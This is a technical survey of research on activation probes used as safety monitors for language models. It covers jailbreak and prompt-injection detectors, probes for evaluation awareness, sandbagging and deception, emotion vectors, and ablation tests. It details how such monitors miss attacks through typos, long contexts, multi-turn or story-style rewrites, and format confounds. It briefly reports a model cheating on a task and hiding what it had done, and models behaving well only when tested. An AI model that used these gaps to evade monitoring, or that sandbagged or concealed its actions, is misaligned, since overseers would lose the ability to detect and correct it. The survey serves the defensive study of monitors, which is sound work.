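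Fomin tried seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its training datasets, and none closed the gap. Projecting out the 16 directions that best identify the dataset lowered average accuracy by 1.75 points. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one set of email attacks but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. The directions that identify a prompt's dataset apparently overlap with those that distinguish attacks from other prompts.

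### Misses at a fixed threshold

As Gao's probes showed, a probe with a good AUROC can still miss attacks at a strict threshold, and it can miss nearly all of them. Suppose every attack of some kind gets the same score, and 94% of harmless prompts score lower. The AUROC is then 0.94. But if a monitor may flag only 5% of harmless prompts, its threshold must be above the attacks' score, because 6% of harmless prompts score higher than the attacks. It therefore catches none of them. In the toy model, where the scores followed a bell curve, a probe with nearly the same AUROC caught 72% of attacks.

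*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) reports cases close to this extreme. On one family of jailbreaks, a linear probe on Llama 2 had an AUROC of nearly 0.9 but caught almost none of the attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate, because their scores were clustered just below the threshold.

A small change in the input can greatly reduce the share of malicious prompts a probe catches at a strict threshold. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added about three ordinary typing errors to each message before a probe read the activation at the message's end. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but the share of malicious prompts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. A typo changes the activations most at the affected token, and the effect fades within about ten tokens. The researchers therefore appended a fixed text of about 30 tokens and retrained the probe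 at the end of that text, which cut the drop in detection from 12 percentage points to 0.6.

A threshold set on one dataset may not transfer to another. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on curated harmless instructions, but on real users' prompts most of their detectors raised false alarms at several times the intended rate. Scores can also shift downward. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the probes mostly underestimated the stakes on new datasets, which leads to misses if the threshold is unchanged.

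A builder should therefore record the share of positives caught in each cell twice, first with the threshold from the source inputs and then with one reset on target negatives to give the intended false-alarm rate. If the second figure is much higher, the probe did respond to the concept, but all its scores were lower on the target inputs. Resetting the threshold fixes this and needs only negative examples from those inputs. If the second figure is still low, the positives don't stand out from the highest-scoring negatives.

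### From short prompts to long ones

A probe can fail on new kinds of input for reasons other than the choice of features, and Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini are an example. Kramár and colleagues trained them mostly on short prompts, then tested them on cyberattack requests placed before, after or near the end of several code repositories. Harmless test prompts made in a similar way averaged over 900,000 tokens. The table compares the failed probes with several attempts to fix them.

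| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% |
| Highest ten-token window | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 4.76% | 1.72% | 32.05% |
| Highest single token, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 20.85% |

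The third probe serves as an upper bound. It missed only 1.34% of the long attacks, so the activations contained the information needed to detect them. But training it cost 22 times as much, because the activations of million-token prompts don't fit into the accelerators' memory. The windowed probe achieved most of the same improvement after training only on short prompts. So did a probe designed by AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best.

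The windowed probe and the ordinary attention probe learned from the same short prompts, so those prompts must have been enough to find a direction that works in long contexts, and the attention probe lost the signal when it averaged over so many tokens. Someone who saw only the 87.88% figure might have concluded that Gemini represents attacks differently in long prompts, and spent a lot of money on training data.

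Taking the maximum can cause false positives on long prompts, because among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens, a few will score high by accident. The probe in the last row adds up the highest token value for each of 20 scores, and it flagged 82.14% of harmless long prompts. Averaging within short windows reduces the effect of a single stray token.

The repairs were also specific to length. The windowed probe missed 26.25% of multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation begins innocently and becomes malicious over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations. It missed 42.46% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. For production, the team recommends sending uncertain cases to a full language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide.

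### How many kinds of example a probe needs

When the pooling isn't at fault, the obvious repair is to add more kinds of input to the training data. How much this helps depends on the concept. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, built probes for three concepts on Gemma 3 27B: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. There were fourteen test datasets, four to six per concept, and the ceiling probes averaged about 0.98 for each concept. Four language models wrote the training conversations. Checkervarty trained probes on between 10 and 590 of these and fitted the results with the curve

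A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)⁻ᵏ).

A(n) is the AUROC after n examples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k sets its steepness. The half-gain size, m, is the number of examples needed to raise the AUROC halfway from L to U. The median m was 22 for the high-stakes and harmful concepts and 164 for instruction-following.

Instruction-following might be harder to learn, or it might consist of more separate cases. A reply can fail an instruction by refusing a harmless request, contradicting a document it was supposed to use, or repeating an earlier answer after the user has supplied new information. To test these explanations, Checkervarty split the training data into kinds, one for each test dataset, and trained on one kind at a time.

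| Concept | Half-gain size, one kind | Mixed examples that replace one of the right kind | Transfer between kinds, generated data | Transfer between kinds, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 7 | about 1 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful | 7 | about 2 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Instruction-following | 11 | about 5 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Within a single kind of input, the three concepts (high-stakes, harmful and instruction-following) are almost equally easy for a probe. Instruction-following differs from the other two mainly because a probe trained on one way of failing an instruction is poor at detecting the others. Checkervarty estimates that this poor transfer accounts for 79% of the difference in half-gain size between instruction-following and the other concepts on generated data, and 66% on real data. The concepts fall in the same order when one kind is left out of training. The remaining kinds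 still provided 95% of the gain for high-stakes and 90% for harmful, but only about two thirds for instruction-following.

This gives builders a way to plan. With K kinds and an average transfer AUROC of T between them, the number of mixed examples needed to replace one of the right kind is roughly

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T).

R is 1 when transfer is perfect (T = 1) and K when transfer is at chance (T = 0.5), because then only one example in K helps. For instruction-following on real data, the formula gives 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.41 = 5.1, and the measured value was 4.7. Estimates were within a factor of two for twelve of the fourteen datasets on real data, and for eight of thirteen on generated data.

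A builder can compute T from generated conversations before seeing any real traffic, but someone still has to list the kinds of input. Checkervarty knew the test datasets when writing the more detailed generation prompts. When the prompts only defined the concept, instruction-following probes averaged 0.71 after 590 examples. When they also listed the six kinds, the averages for the four generators ranged from 0.71 to 0.93. With real examples of the right kind, scores reached at least 0.99 on every dataset. With generated examples, they levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96, so adding more wouldn't close the gap.

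I should not infer too much from three concepts, though the ordering did hold on real data and across three smaller models.

### Asking the model to classify the input first

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, kept the same training datasets but changed what the network computes. They added an instruction after the user's message to begin the response by labelling the input as malicious or benign. The probe read the activation at the end of this instruction. The system then discarded the instruction, so the user got the same answer as without it.

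They tested this with LODO on 13 benchmarks, nine of which contain attacks. AUROC can't be computed on attacks alone, so they compared each set of attacks with one shared pool of harmless prompts. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in points, compared with adding nothing.

| Added text | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
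| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |
| Classify as A or B, with no meaning given | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |

The meaningless labels worked about as well as the real ones, except at a strict threshold, where naming the real classes helped. Qwen gained little, perhaps because its probe was already good.

On Gemma, the request to classify also raised transfer between attack datasets from 0.74 to 0.93. David and Fomin think the request aligns directions that had differed between sources. If so, the undercount depends partly on what the model is doing when the probe reads its activations. Adding the instruction can therefore help with monitoring, but a researcher learns less about how the model represents attacks in ordinary use, because the instruction may have created the common direction.

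### Inputs nobody thought of

A transfer matrix can only reveal misses on the kinds of input it includes. Adding datasets helps only if they are really different. If they share a method of construction, LODO overestimates how well a probe generalizes. In an extreme case from *Rift* (2026), a probe on a small Qwen model was trained to detect lies about one domain, such as geography, and tested on lies about others, such as science. All six transfers had an AUROC of 1.000. But every domain used the same template, and *Rift* notes that the probe may have learned the template. The six scores are therefore weak evidence of generalization, and a single test in another format would have been more informative.

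Datasets collected for different purposes differ in too many ways at once. Role-play and sandbagging differ in subject, in the wording of the answers, and in whether the prompt requires the behaviour. The 0.263 undercount between them could come from any of these or from a real difference between two kinds of deception. Crossed designs, which vary the concept and the cue independently, can separate some of these explanations.

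A low transfer score doesn't show why a probe failed, since a confound, a feature tied to a cue or faulty pooling can each produce one. Inspecting the probe's features may not reveal the cause either. Using a sparse autoencoder, Fomin found that 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights depended heavily on one dataset or another, so they looked like shortcuts that would fail on new data. But removing all 14 lowered the LODO AUROC by 0.1 points, because other features took their place.

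## When the probe reads the cue and not the concept

When a probe fails on a new kind of input, a confound is the first explanation to check. Positive and negative examples usually come from different places, so they nearly always differ in something besides the concept. Checking is also fairly easy, because the builder can write new examples in which the suspected confound and the concept are no longer correlated. It makes sense to conclude that the network represents the concept differently on the new inputs only after this check.

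A crossed design contains every combination of the concept and the suspected confound. Research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, shows why all the combinations are needed. A model with this ability could behave well only during tests. Researchers have trained probes to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages and taken the probes' success as a sign of evaluation awareness. But benchmark questions usually have a rigid format, such as four lettered options, and a probe could detect that instead.

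Let m be the average activation on casual messages from real use, f the shift that benchmark format adds, and c the shift that an evaluation context adds. If the shifts simply add up, benchmark questions average m + f + c. A difference-of-means probe trained on the usual contrast then has

w = (m + f + c) − m = f + c,

which contains the whole format shift. Now add the two missing combinations, casual evaluation prompts (m + c) and real requests in benchmark format (m + f). With equal numbers of all four, the format shift cancels:

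w = ½[(m + f + c) + (m + c)] − ½[(m + f) + m] = c.

More generally, if a share p of the evaluation prompts and a share q of the deployment prompts have benchmark format, the result is c + (p − q)f. The f term disappears only if the format is equally common in both sets. In the usual contrast, p is 1 and q is 0, so the result is c + f.

### The four cells

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used this kind of design with Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark questions came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which test general knowledge, science and arithmetic. The casual deployment prompts were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. To get deployment prompts in benchmark format, Devbunova had DeepSeek-V3, a language model, rewrite suitable ShareGPT requests as multiple-choice questions or word problems. The casual evaluation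 prompts were the first turn of each dialogue in MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations.

The table gives the share of prompts in each cell that two logistic-regression probes labelled as evaluation.

| Training data | Benchmark questions (evaluation) | Casual evaluation prompts | Casual requests (deployment) | Requests rewritten as benchmark items (deployment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
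| Benchmark questions against casual requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four cells | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe is nearly perfect on the two kinds of prompt it was trained on, so a builder who tested only those would think it worked. But it labels 94.5% of the rewritten requests from real users as evaluation, and none of the casual evaluation prompts. Putting a prompt into benchmark format raises the share labelled evaluation by about 97 percentage points on average, while changing its context from deployment to evaluation raises it by only about 2. For the second probe, format raises the share by about 3 points and context by about 96.

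Devbunova ruled out some narrower explanations of the first probe's behaviour. Benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and ShareGPT messages 113, so she sampled ShareGPT to match the benchmark lengths. The probe labelled almost none of the casual requests as evaluation when they were rewritten in a formal, academic tone, so formality was not the cue. DeepSeek had filled in answers in some of the rewritten items. With these answers left in, the probe labelled only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation, and removing them raised this to 94–95%. Real benchmark prompts leave the answer blank, which may be part of the format the probe had learned. The results were almost the same at every layer tested from 8 to 31.

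### What the second probe may have learned

The second probe may still rely on a cue, because the design crosses context with format but not with the corpus the text came from. Every deployment prompt, rewritten or not, began as a ShareGPT message, and no evaluation prompt did. A probe that detected the kinds of things people ask ChatGPT would classify all four cells correctly without representing evaluation. In the algebra above, w would equal c plus the average difference between the corpora, and the four cells can't separate those two terms.

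The rewriting adds another confound. Among the items in benchmark format, DeepSeek wrote all the deployment items and none of the evaluation items. The second probe could therefore separate them by DeepSeek's style, a risk that also arose with the generated spam emails.

The 100% on casual evaluation prompts is suspicious in itself. The first turn of a MuTual dialogue is just someone saying something, without the question that would make it a test. If a person couldn't tell from this text that it belongs to an evaluation, a probe that always can is probably using the corpus. (The two rows of the table also aren't equally hard tests. The second probe trained on 80% of the prompts in each cell and was tested on the rest, while the first had never seen two of the cells.)

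Devbunova also gave both probes 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, and neither probe labelled any of them as evaluation. Devbunova concludes that the probes shouldn't serve as general safety monitors. But these are also evaluation prompts in casual format from a corpus the second probe hadn't seen, and it missed all of them. The lack of any sign of a test in a bare harmful request doesn't seem to explain this, since the MuTual prompts also lack one and the probe got every one of those right.

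A better design would use several corpora in each cell, hold one out, and have the same model rewrite both the evaluation and the deployment prompts. Devbunova's main result doesn't depend on these changes, because the rewritten requests show that the first probe responded to format.

### More models and more controls

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used the same four cells in a study of 37 open models. They built difference-of-means probes for ten Gemma models from a separate set of contrasting prompts. On Devbunova's data, AUROC at each model's best layer ranged from 0.631 to 0.752 and averaged 0.70. These figures are somewhat too high because the team used the test scores to pick the best of 25 to 47 layers. The average over all layers was only 0.51, so any signal that survives the change of format is weak or confined to a few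 layers.

They also asked the models directly whether a prompt came from an evaluation. In 32 runs on the crossed data, the best AUROC was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts to 0.508 on the crossed data, because it mostly answered according to format.

The paper's case for a representation that doesn't depend on format rests largely on a different experiment. Nayan and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe on questions that ask Gemma 2 9B whether it is under its developers' oversight, then changed the prompts in ways that disrupted the model's answers. The model's accuracy fell from 0.575 to as low as 0.338, while the probe's AUROC stayed between 0.983 and 0.991. This shows that the model can answer wrongly while its activations still separate the two classes. But each change added a fixed passage, such as a request for a particular answer format or a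 notice that the AI is undergoing testing, to prompts of both classes, so any confound in the original wording remained. A difference-of-means probe on the same data stayed near chance, which Nayan and colleagues take as evidence against leakage between training and test items. This evidence is weak, because logistic regression can use small, consistent differences that barely change the class averages.

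Individual features can show patterns that are lost in a crossed average. The team used a sparse autoencoder on the small Gemma 3 1B and ranked its features by how much more active they were on evaluation prompts than on deployment prompts. The table shows the average activation of two of the top three features.

| Feature | Benchmark evaluation | Casual evaluation | Casual deployment | Benchmark deployment |
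|---|---|---|---|---|
| 547 | 1.6 | 44.6 | 13.8 | 2.7 |
| 15800 | 12.3 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Feature 547 ranks as an evaluation feature only because it is so active on the MuTual prompts. It is nearly inactive on benchmark questions, which fits the suspicion that MuTual differs from the other corpora in ways unrelated to evaluation. Feature 15800 is active on genuine benchmark questions but not on rewritten requests or casual evaluation prompts, so neither format nor context alone explains its activity. Averaging over the cells would give both features weight in an evaluation probe, although neither detects evaluation in general. Researchers should therefore report scores for each cell separately, even when the training data is balanced.

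### Text that gives the behaviour away

Some probes can use a cue that is easier to detect than format, because the text around a behaviour often mentions that behaviour. To collect examples of sandbagging, a researcher may tell the model in the system prompt to do badly. The model may also write in its reasoning that it will pick a wrong answer. A probe could detect the instruction or the stated plan without ever responding to the underperformance itself.

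*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* measures how much this matters for sandbagging, sycophancy and biased answers. Filtering out the tokens that reveal the behaviour lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. Filtering may not remove all the evidence, because attention copies information to later tokens. A token in the final answer can carry traces of a system prompt that the probe is never given.

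The paper therefore also tests the probes on models trained to show the behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the probes' AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation, and 0.51 for sandbagging, which is close to chance, compared with 0.89. But a model trained to underperform may do so through a different internal mechanism from one following an instruction, so the probe could have missed a real feature of sandbagging that the training created. A ceiling probe trained on these models would show whether the behaviour can still be detected.

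Probes don't always depend this heavily on an instruction. In Luikham's experiments, the probe built from instructed deception still scored 0.918 when the model deceived without being told to. But those answers contained the false statements, whereas a deliberately wrong exam answer can look just like an honest mistake.

### Harmful requests and harmful-sounding ones

Collections of harmful and harmless requests differ in unintended ways. AdvBench prompts all end in a full stop, while those in Alpaca, a common source of harmless instructions, usually don't. Llorente-Saguer (2026) points out in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* that punctuation alone separates the two collections almost perfectly. A probe that reads the last token might therefore separate them using only the full stop. After stripping the final punctuation, he fitted directions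 on AdvBench and Alpaca for 12 small models and tested them on a mixture that included two other harmful collections and harmless prompts with alarming words. The best method averaged an AUROC of 0.982, so the full stop doesn't fully explain the separation.

Wording is a more serious problem. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers on last-token activations and found that a simple word-count method did about as well on familiar data. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request but keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A classifier for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, was 99.5% accurate on the original data but wrongly flagged 79.4% of the harmless rewrites. After GPT-4o paraphrased those rewrites, the classifier flagged only 4%.

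This experiment tested harmful requests in the original phrasing and harmless ones in both phrasings, but not harmful requests that GPT-4o had paraphrased in the same way. If the classifier missed those, phrasing would explain nearly all of its results. Catching them would mean it had learned both harm and phrasing, and that the original phrasing alone was enough to make it flag a request. The team also found that the language models could sort harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly when asked, but they tested this on the original collections, where alarming words would help the models as well.

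Better training examples reduce the problem but don't remove it. XSTest pairs requests that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on this collection and tested them only on types of request that were absent from training. The probes beat a classifier that saw only the text by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC, so the activations did contain information beyond the words. On prompts from other collections, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of requests that sounded harmful but weren't. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. That seems right, and comparing them with the text-only classifier shows how much else they detect. Such a classifier takes almost no compute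 to run, and any score for a harmful-request probe is hard to interpret without one.

### An AUROC below one half

*The Illusion of Intent* seems to give the strongest evidence that probes detect keywords. Removing highly predictive words from malicious prompts lowered its probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10, which the paper interprets as a collapse of the signal.

A probe with no signal has an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC of 0.10 means that a random harmless prompt outscores a random malicious one 90% of the time, so reversing the sign of every score would give an AUROC of 0.90. Under the toy model's bell-curve assumption, 0.10 = Φ(d/√2) gives d = −1.81. The malicious prompts therefore score an average of 1.81 standard deviations below the harmless ones, a large difference in the wrong direction.

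Such a reversal could come from the editing. If someone deletes "kill" from the malicious prompts but leaves it in harmless prompts about killing Python processes, a keyword detector will rank the harmless prompts higher. The reversal could also come from a feature that the probe had weighted the wrong way, whose effect was too small to notice while the keywords were present. Either way, the result is good evidence that the probe depended on the deleted words, but no evidence that the model represents the edited malicious and harmless prompts the same way. A new probe trained on the edited prompts would show how much of the difference a probe can still detect.

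Llorente-Saguer reports an "effective AUROC", max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC), for methods that find a direction without labels and so don't identify which end means harm. This is a reasonable way to test whether a direction carries information. It would be misleading for a monitor, because a probe that flags the wrong prompts and has an AUROC of 0.10 would be given a score of 0.90. Nobody can tell that the sign needs reversing without labelled examples of the new inputs.

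### Reasoning types, and a control that removes too much

Crossing the cue with the concept is impossible when each class comes from a single dataset. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen3 14B on 250 questions each from a deductive, an inductive and an abductive benchmark (abduction means choosing the best explanation). The probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. The team then used a regression to remove whatever the dataset's identity, the number of answer options and the length of the response could predict. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and they concluded that format explained the whole separation.

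The probe's accuracy would have fallen even if the probe had found a genuine direction for deduction. Each dataset stands for exactly one type of reasoning, so regressing out the dataset removes the differences between types along with the formatting. It essentially subtracts each group's average activation, which leaves all three groups with the same average. The difference of means is then zero, and logistic regression does best by giving every direction a weight of zero.

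The experiment shows that 100% accuracy is not evidence of separate reasoning types. A more informative comparison used only the two datasets with four answer options. The probe still distinguished them almost perfectly, so it didn't depend on the number of options. Going further would require several datasets for each type of reasoning, or questions on the same material that call for different types.

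### Emotion vectors built from stories

The most extensive attempt to show that a probe reads its concept rather than its cue concerns emotions. In April 2026, Anthropic published 171 "emotion vectors" for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, one for each of 171 words such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, about 205,000 stories in all. The instructions forbade it to name the emotion. For each story they averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for emotion e is

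v_e = P(ā_e − ā),

where ā_e is the average over that emotion's stories and ā the average over all emotions. P removes the main directions of variation in a set of emotionally neutral transcripts, enough of them to account for half the variance there.

Every vector in this construction comes from stories, so the subtraction cancels whatever the stories have in common. Every topic appears equally often under every emotion, so topic largely cancels too. The kinds of events associated with each emotion remain a confound, because stories about desperate people will contain more debts and deadlines than stories about calm people, whatever their topic.

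The team then tested the vectors on text other than stories. They searched a large collection of web documents and chats for the passages that scored highest on each vector, and found that those passages illustrated the right emotion. As with Goodfire's reward-hacking direction, this check gives little evidence about what the vectors miss. They also wrote twelve user messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one about a dog that died that morning, and the matching vector generally responded strongly.

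Neither test rules out that the vectors respond to vocabulary. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the story procedure using static word vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every context. Averaging them over a story discards word order. With 12 emotions and 709 stories from an independent replication, directions built this way separated each emotion from the others with an average AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88 on new topics. The vector for the emotion's name alone reached 0.75 to 0.80, although the name never appeared in the stories. Stories that avoid the word "grief" can still mention funerals and tears. Success on such stories therefore can't rule out that Claude's vectors respond to vocabulary, though Barenholtz doesn't show that they do.

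Other tests by Sofroniew and colleagues are much harder to explain by vocabulary. In one, a user reports taking Tylenol, and only the number of milligrams changes. The "terrified" vector was more active at 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg, but only in later layers, where the model has combined the number with its context. In another, a user says that a marriage has been going either well or badly, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In late layers, the "happy" vector differed between the two versions throughout the identical description, where averaged word vectors would be exactly the same. Barenholtz agrees that such a baseline cannot explain the scenarios with graded quantities.

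### Emotions that the story vectors miss

The same research found emotional information that the story vectors probably miss. The team generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, gave each speaker a random emotion, and built new vectors for the current speaker's emotion and for the other participant's. The current-speaker vectors resembled the story vectors, and the two sets agreed fairly well on new texts (an average r² of 0.66). The other-participant vectors were nearly perpendicular to the current-speaker vectors. A difference-of-means vector is the average shift that an emotion causes in the activations, so a probe perpendicular to it would hardly respond to that shift. The stories alone would have given no reason to suspect that the other-participant vectors existed.

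Broader training data did not guarantee a better probe. The researchers wanted a probe that would track a character's emotion even when the emotion didn't affect what the character said. They trained a classifier for 15 emotions on five kinds of dialogue, including some in which a character hid an emotion or talked about something else. Its accuracy on held-out dialogues ranged from 39% to 83%, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But it was barely active on ordinary documents, and the passages it scored highest contained little recognisable emotion. The researchers suspect that it had fitted quirks of the generated dialogues, a problem that the held-out scores did not reveal.

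### Emotion or situation

Sofroniew and colleagues concede that the vectors may partly reflect the circumstances in which the stories evoke each emotion. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that they understate the problem, because any method that starts from human emotion categories recovers whatever varies with those categories. The model might instead represent situations, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is watching or whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector for desperation would respond to running out of options even if the model had no representation of desperation itself.

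Peiris draws on Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. In that report, the "desperate" vector rose while the model was failing at a task and fell once it found a way forward, even by cheating. In one case, vectors for hope and satisfaction rose as the model presented a wrong proof. Peiris finds this hard to reconcile with the vectors representing emotions. But people are often satisfied with wrong proofs, and an emotion would follow how well the work seemed to be going, so the episode fits whether the vectors represent emotions or situations. Steering with the vectors also changes the model's behaviour, but steering with a direction that represents a situation could have the same effect.

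The general objection is correct and applies to every probe built from labelled examples, as the formula for the difference of means showed. But a crossed design can still separate emotion from any situation that someone can specify, such as having few options left.

Anthropic's tests do this only in part. The Tylenol test varies fear and danger together, so it answers the objection about keywords but not the one about situations. A better test uses sentences in which two people have different emotions. When the text later refers to one of them with a word like "her", the vector for that person's emotion becomes active in the later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stays low. The sentences name the emotions and needn't describe circumstances that would cause them, so this result is harder to explain by situation alone.

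Peiris also points out that the vectors can't show anything outside the space they span. The 171 vectors span at most 170 dimensions, because subtracting the overall average makes them sum to zero. In the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features, including some for concealment and avoiding suspicion, to examine episodes in which the model hid what it had done, but gave no emotion scores for those episodes. Peiris proposes running the emotion vectors on them. If the vectors stayed flat while the concealment features were active, a monitor based on emotions would miss the concealment.

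That experiment would measure what the vectors miss, but not what they respond to. To test that, one could write stories in which a calm person and a desperate person receive the same eviction notice, and others in which both are comfortably off. If the "desperate" vector responded more to the calm person facing eviction than to the desperate person who was comfortably off, it would be responding mainly to the situation.

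## Removing what the probe found and measuring what remains

Crossed designs change the inputs and leave the network alone. Ablation leaves the inputs alone and changes the network's activations while it runs. A researcher deletes the direction that a probe found and observes whether the model behaves differently. For a direction w of length 1, the deletion replaces each activation h at the chosen layer with

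h′ = h − (h · w)w.

Because w · w = 1, the projection h′ · w is zero for every input, so the old probe gives every input the same score. The later layers then compute from h′.

Deleting the direction a probe found often doesn't remove the concept from the layer, but researchers usually interpret the results as if it did. If the model gets much worse at a task that involves the concept, they conclude that it was using the information the probe read. If its performance doesn't change, they conclude that the information was there but the model didn't use it. Suppose someone deletes a deception direction built from stories and the model still deceives in role-play. By the second conclusion, the model doesn't need its representation of deception in order to deceive, but that representation may still be in the layer.

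### Two copies of one bit

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a small counterexample. Let y be 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent, and suppose that a layer stores it twice, so that h = (y, y). A probe that reads the first coordinate has w = (1, 0). Deleting this direction leaves h′ = (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second coordinate as accurately as the old one read it from the first.

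The effect on the model's behaviour depends on which copy of y the later layers use. If they use the removed copy, performance collapses even though the layer still contains y. Performance stays the same if they use the remaining copy, even though the model may depend on y completely. A large drop therefore shows that the model relied on the removed copy, but no drop doesn't show that it can do without y.

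The remedy is to train a new probe on the ablated activations and see whether it works. This refit check requires fitting one more probe, and Jiang ran it on small networks trained for three tasks. In the parity task, the network outputs whether the number of ones so far is odd after each binary digit. In the permutation task, it tracks how a series of swaps and rotations has rearranged three items. In the bracket task, it outputs how many brackets are open. The networks had four layers and 128-dimensional activations. They included a transformer, two versions of Mamba (a design that updates a running state instead of using attention) and two older recurrent networks, each trained four times.

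A logistic-regression probe on the transformer's first layer predicted the number of open brackets with an accuracy of 1.000. After Jiang removed the direction that probe had found, a new probe also scored 1.000. For parity in Mamba's last layer, accuracy was 0.987 before the removal and 0.988 after it. In 58 of 60 combinations of task, network and training run, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the first probe's.

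The same deletions lowered the networks' accuracy by close to a third on brackets but by only 0.0% to 4.9% on parity and permutations. This difference does not show that the networks use their representation of brackets or that they ignore their representation of parity, because the refit check found that the information was still there in both cases.

### Deleting directions until no linear probe works

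If one deletion isn't enough, a researcher can repeat the process. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method for this called iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Delete every direction that the classifier reads.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and delete its directions too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

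The deleted directions span a subspace, which a single matrix can remove from any activation. Ravfogel and colleagues developed this method, INLP, to remove gender from word vectors. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy, so INLP had removed only the information that a linear classifier can use.

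Jiang ran INLP at the first layer where a probe could read the target well, then deleted the whole subspace it found while the model ran. Deleting many directions can damage a network whatever they contain, so he also deleted random subspaces of the same size. The table includes two small pretrained language models, Pythia 160M and Mamba 130M, which he fine-tuned on the tasks. The loss is relative, so 1 means the model's performance fell to chance.

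| Task and model | Average directions deleted | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Loss, probe subspace | Loss, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, small transformer | 96 of 128 | 0.656 (0.5) | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Parity, small Mamba | 72 of 128 | 0.512 (0.5) | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Parity, Pythia 160M | 140 of 768 | 0.538 (0.5) | 0.713 | 0.024 |
| Parity, Mamba 130M | 255 of 768 | 0.635 (0.5) | 0.886 | 0.013 |
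| Brackets, Pythia 160M | 256 of 768 | 0.420 (0.09) | 0.918 | 0.418 |

Deleting the larger subspace removed 0.71 and 0.89 of the two pretrained models' accuracy above chance, while deleting random subspaces removed less than 0.03. This reverses the conclusion from single-direction ablation, which had suggested that the models hardly used their representation of parity.

The bracket result for Pythia shows why the control is necessary. Deleting a random third of the layer already causes a loss of 0.418. Without that comparison, the loss of 0.918 would look like stronger evidence than either pretrained model gives on parity. In the small networks, INLP used its full budget of 100 directions on brackets, and deleting 100 random directions caused losses between 0.307 and 0.641. Jiang therefore compared those networks after 32 deletions. The transformer had then lost 0.829, against 0.038 for the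 random control. The evidence is weaker for one of the recurrent networks, where the figures were 0.571 and 0.281.

These random subspaces match the probe's subspace in size, but not necessarily in how much the activations vary within them. A deletion that removes more variation could do more damage whatever concept it targets. Jiang matched the variation when he tested single directions, and deleting the matched random directions caused a loss of at most 0.004. A similar control for whole subspaces would make the larger losses more convincing.

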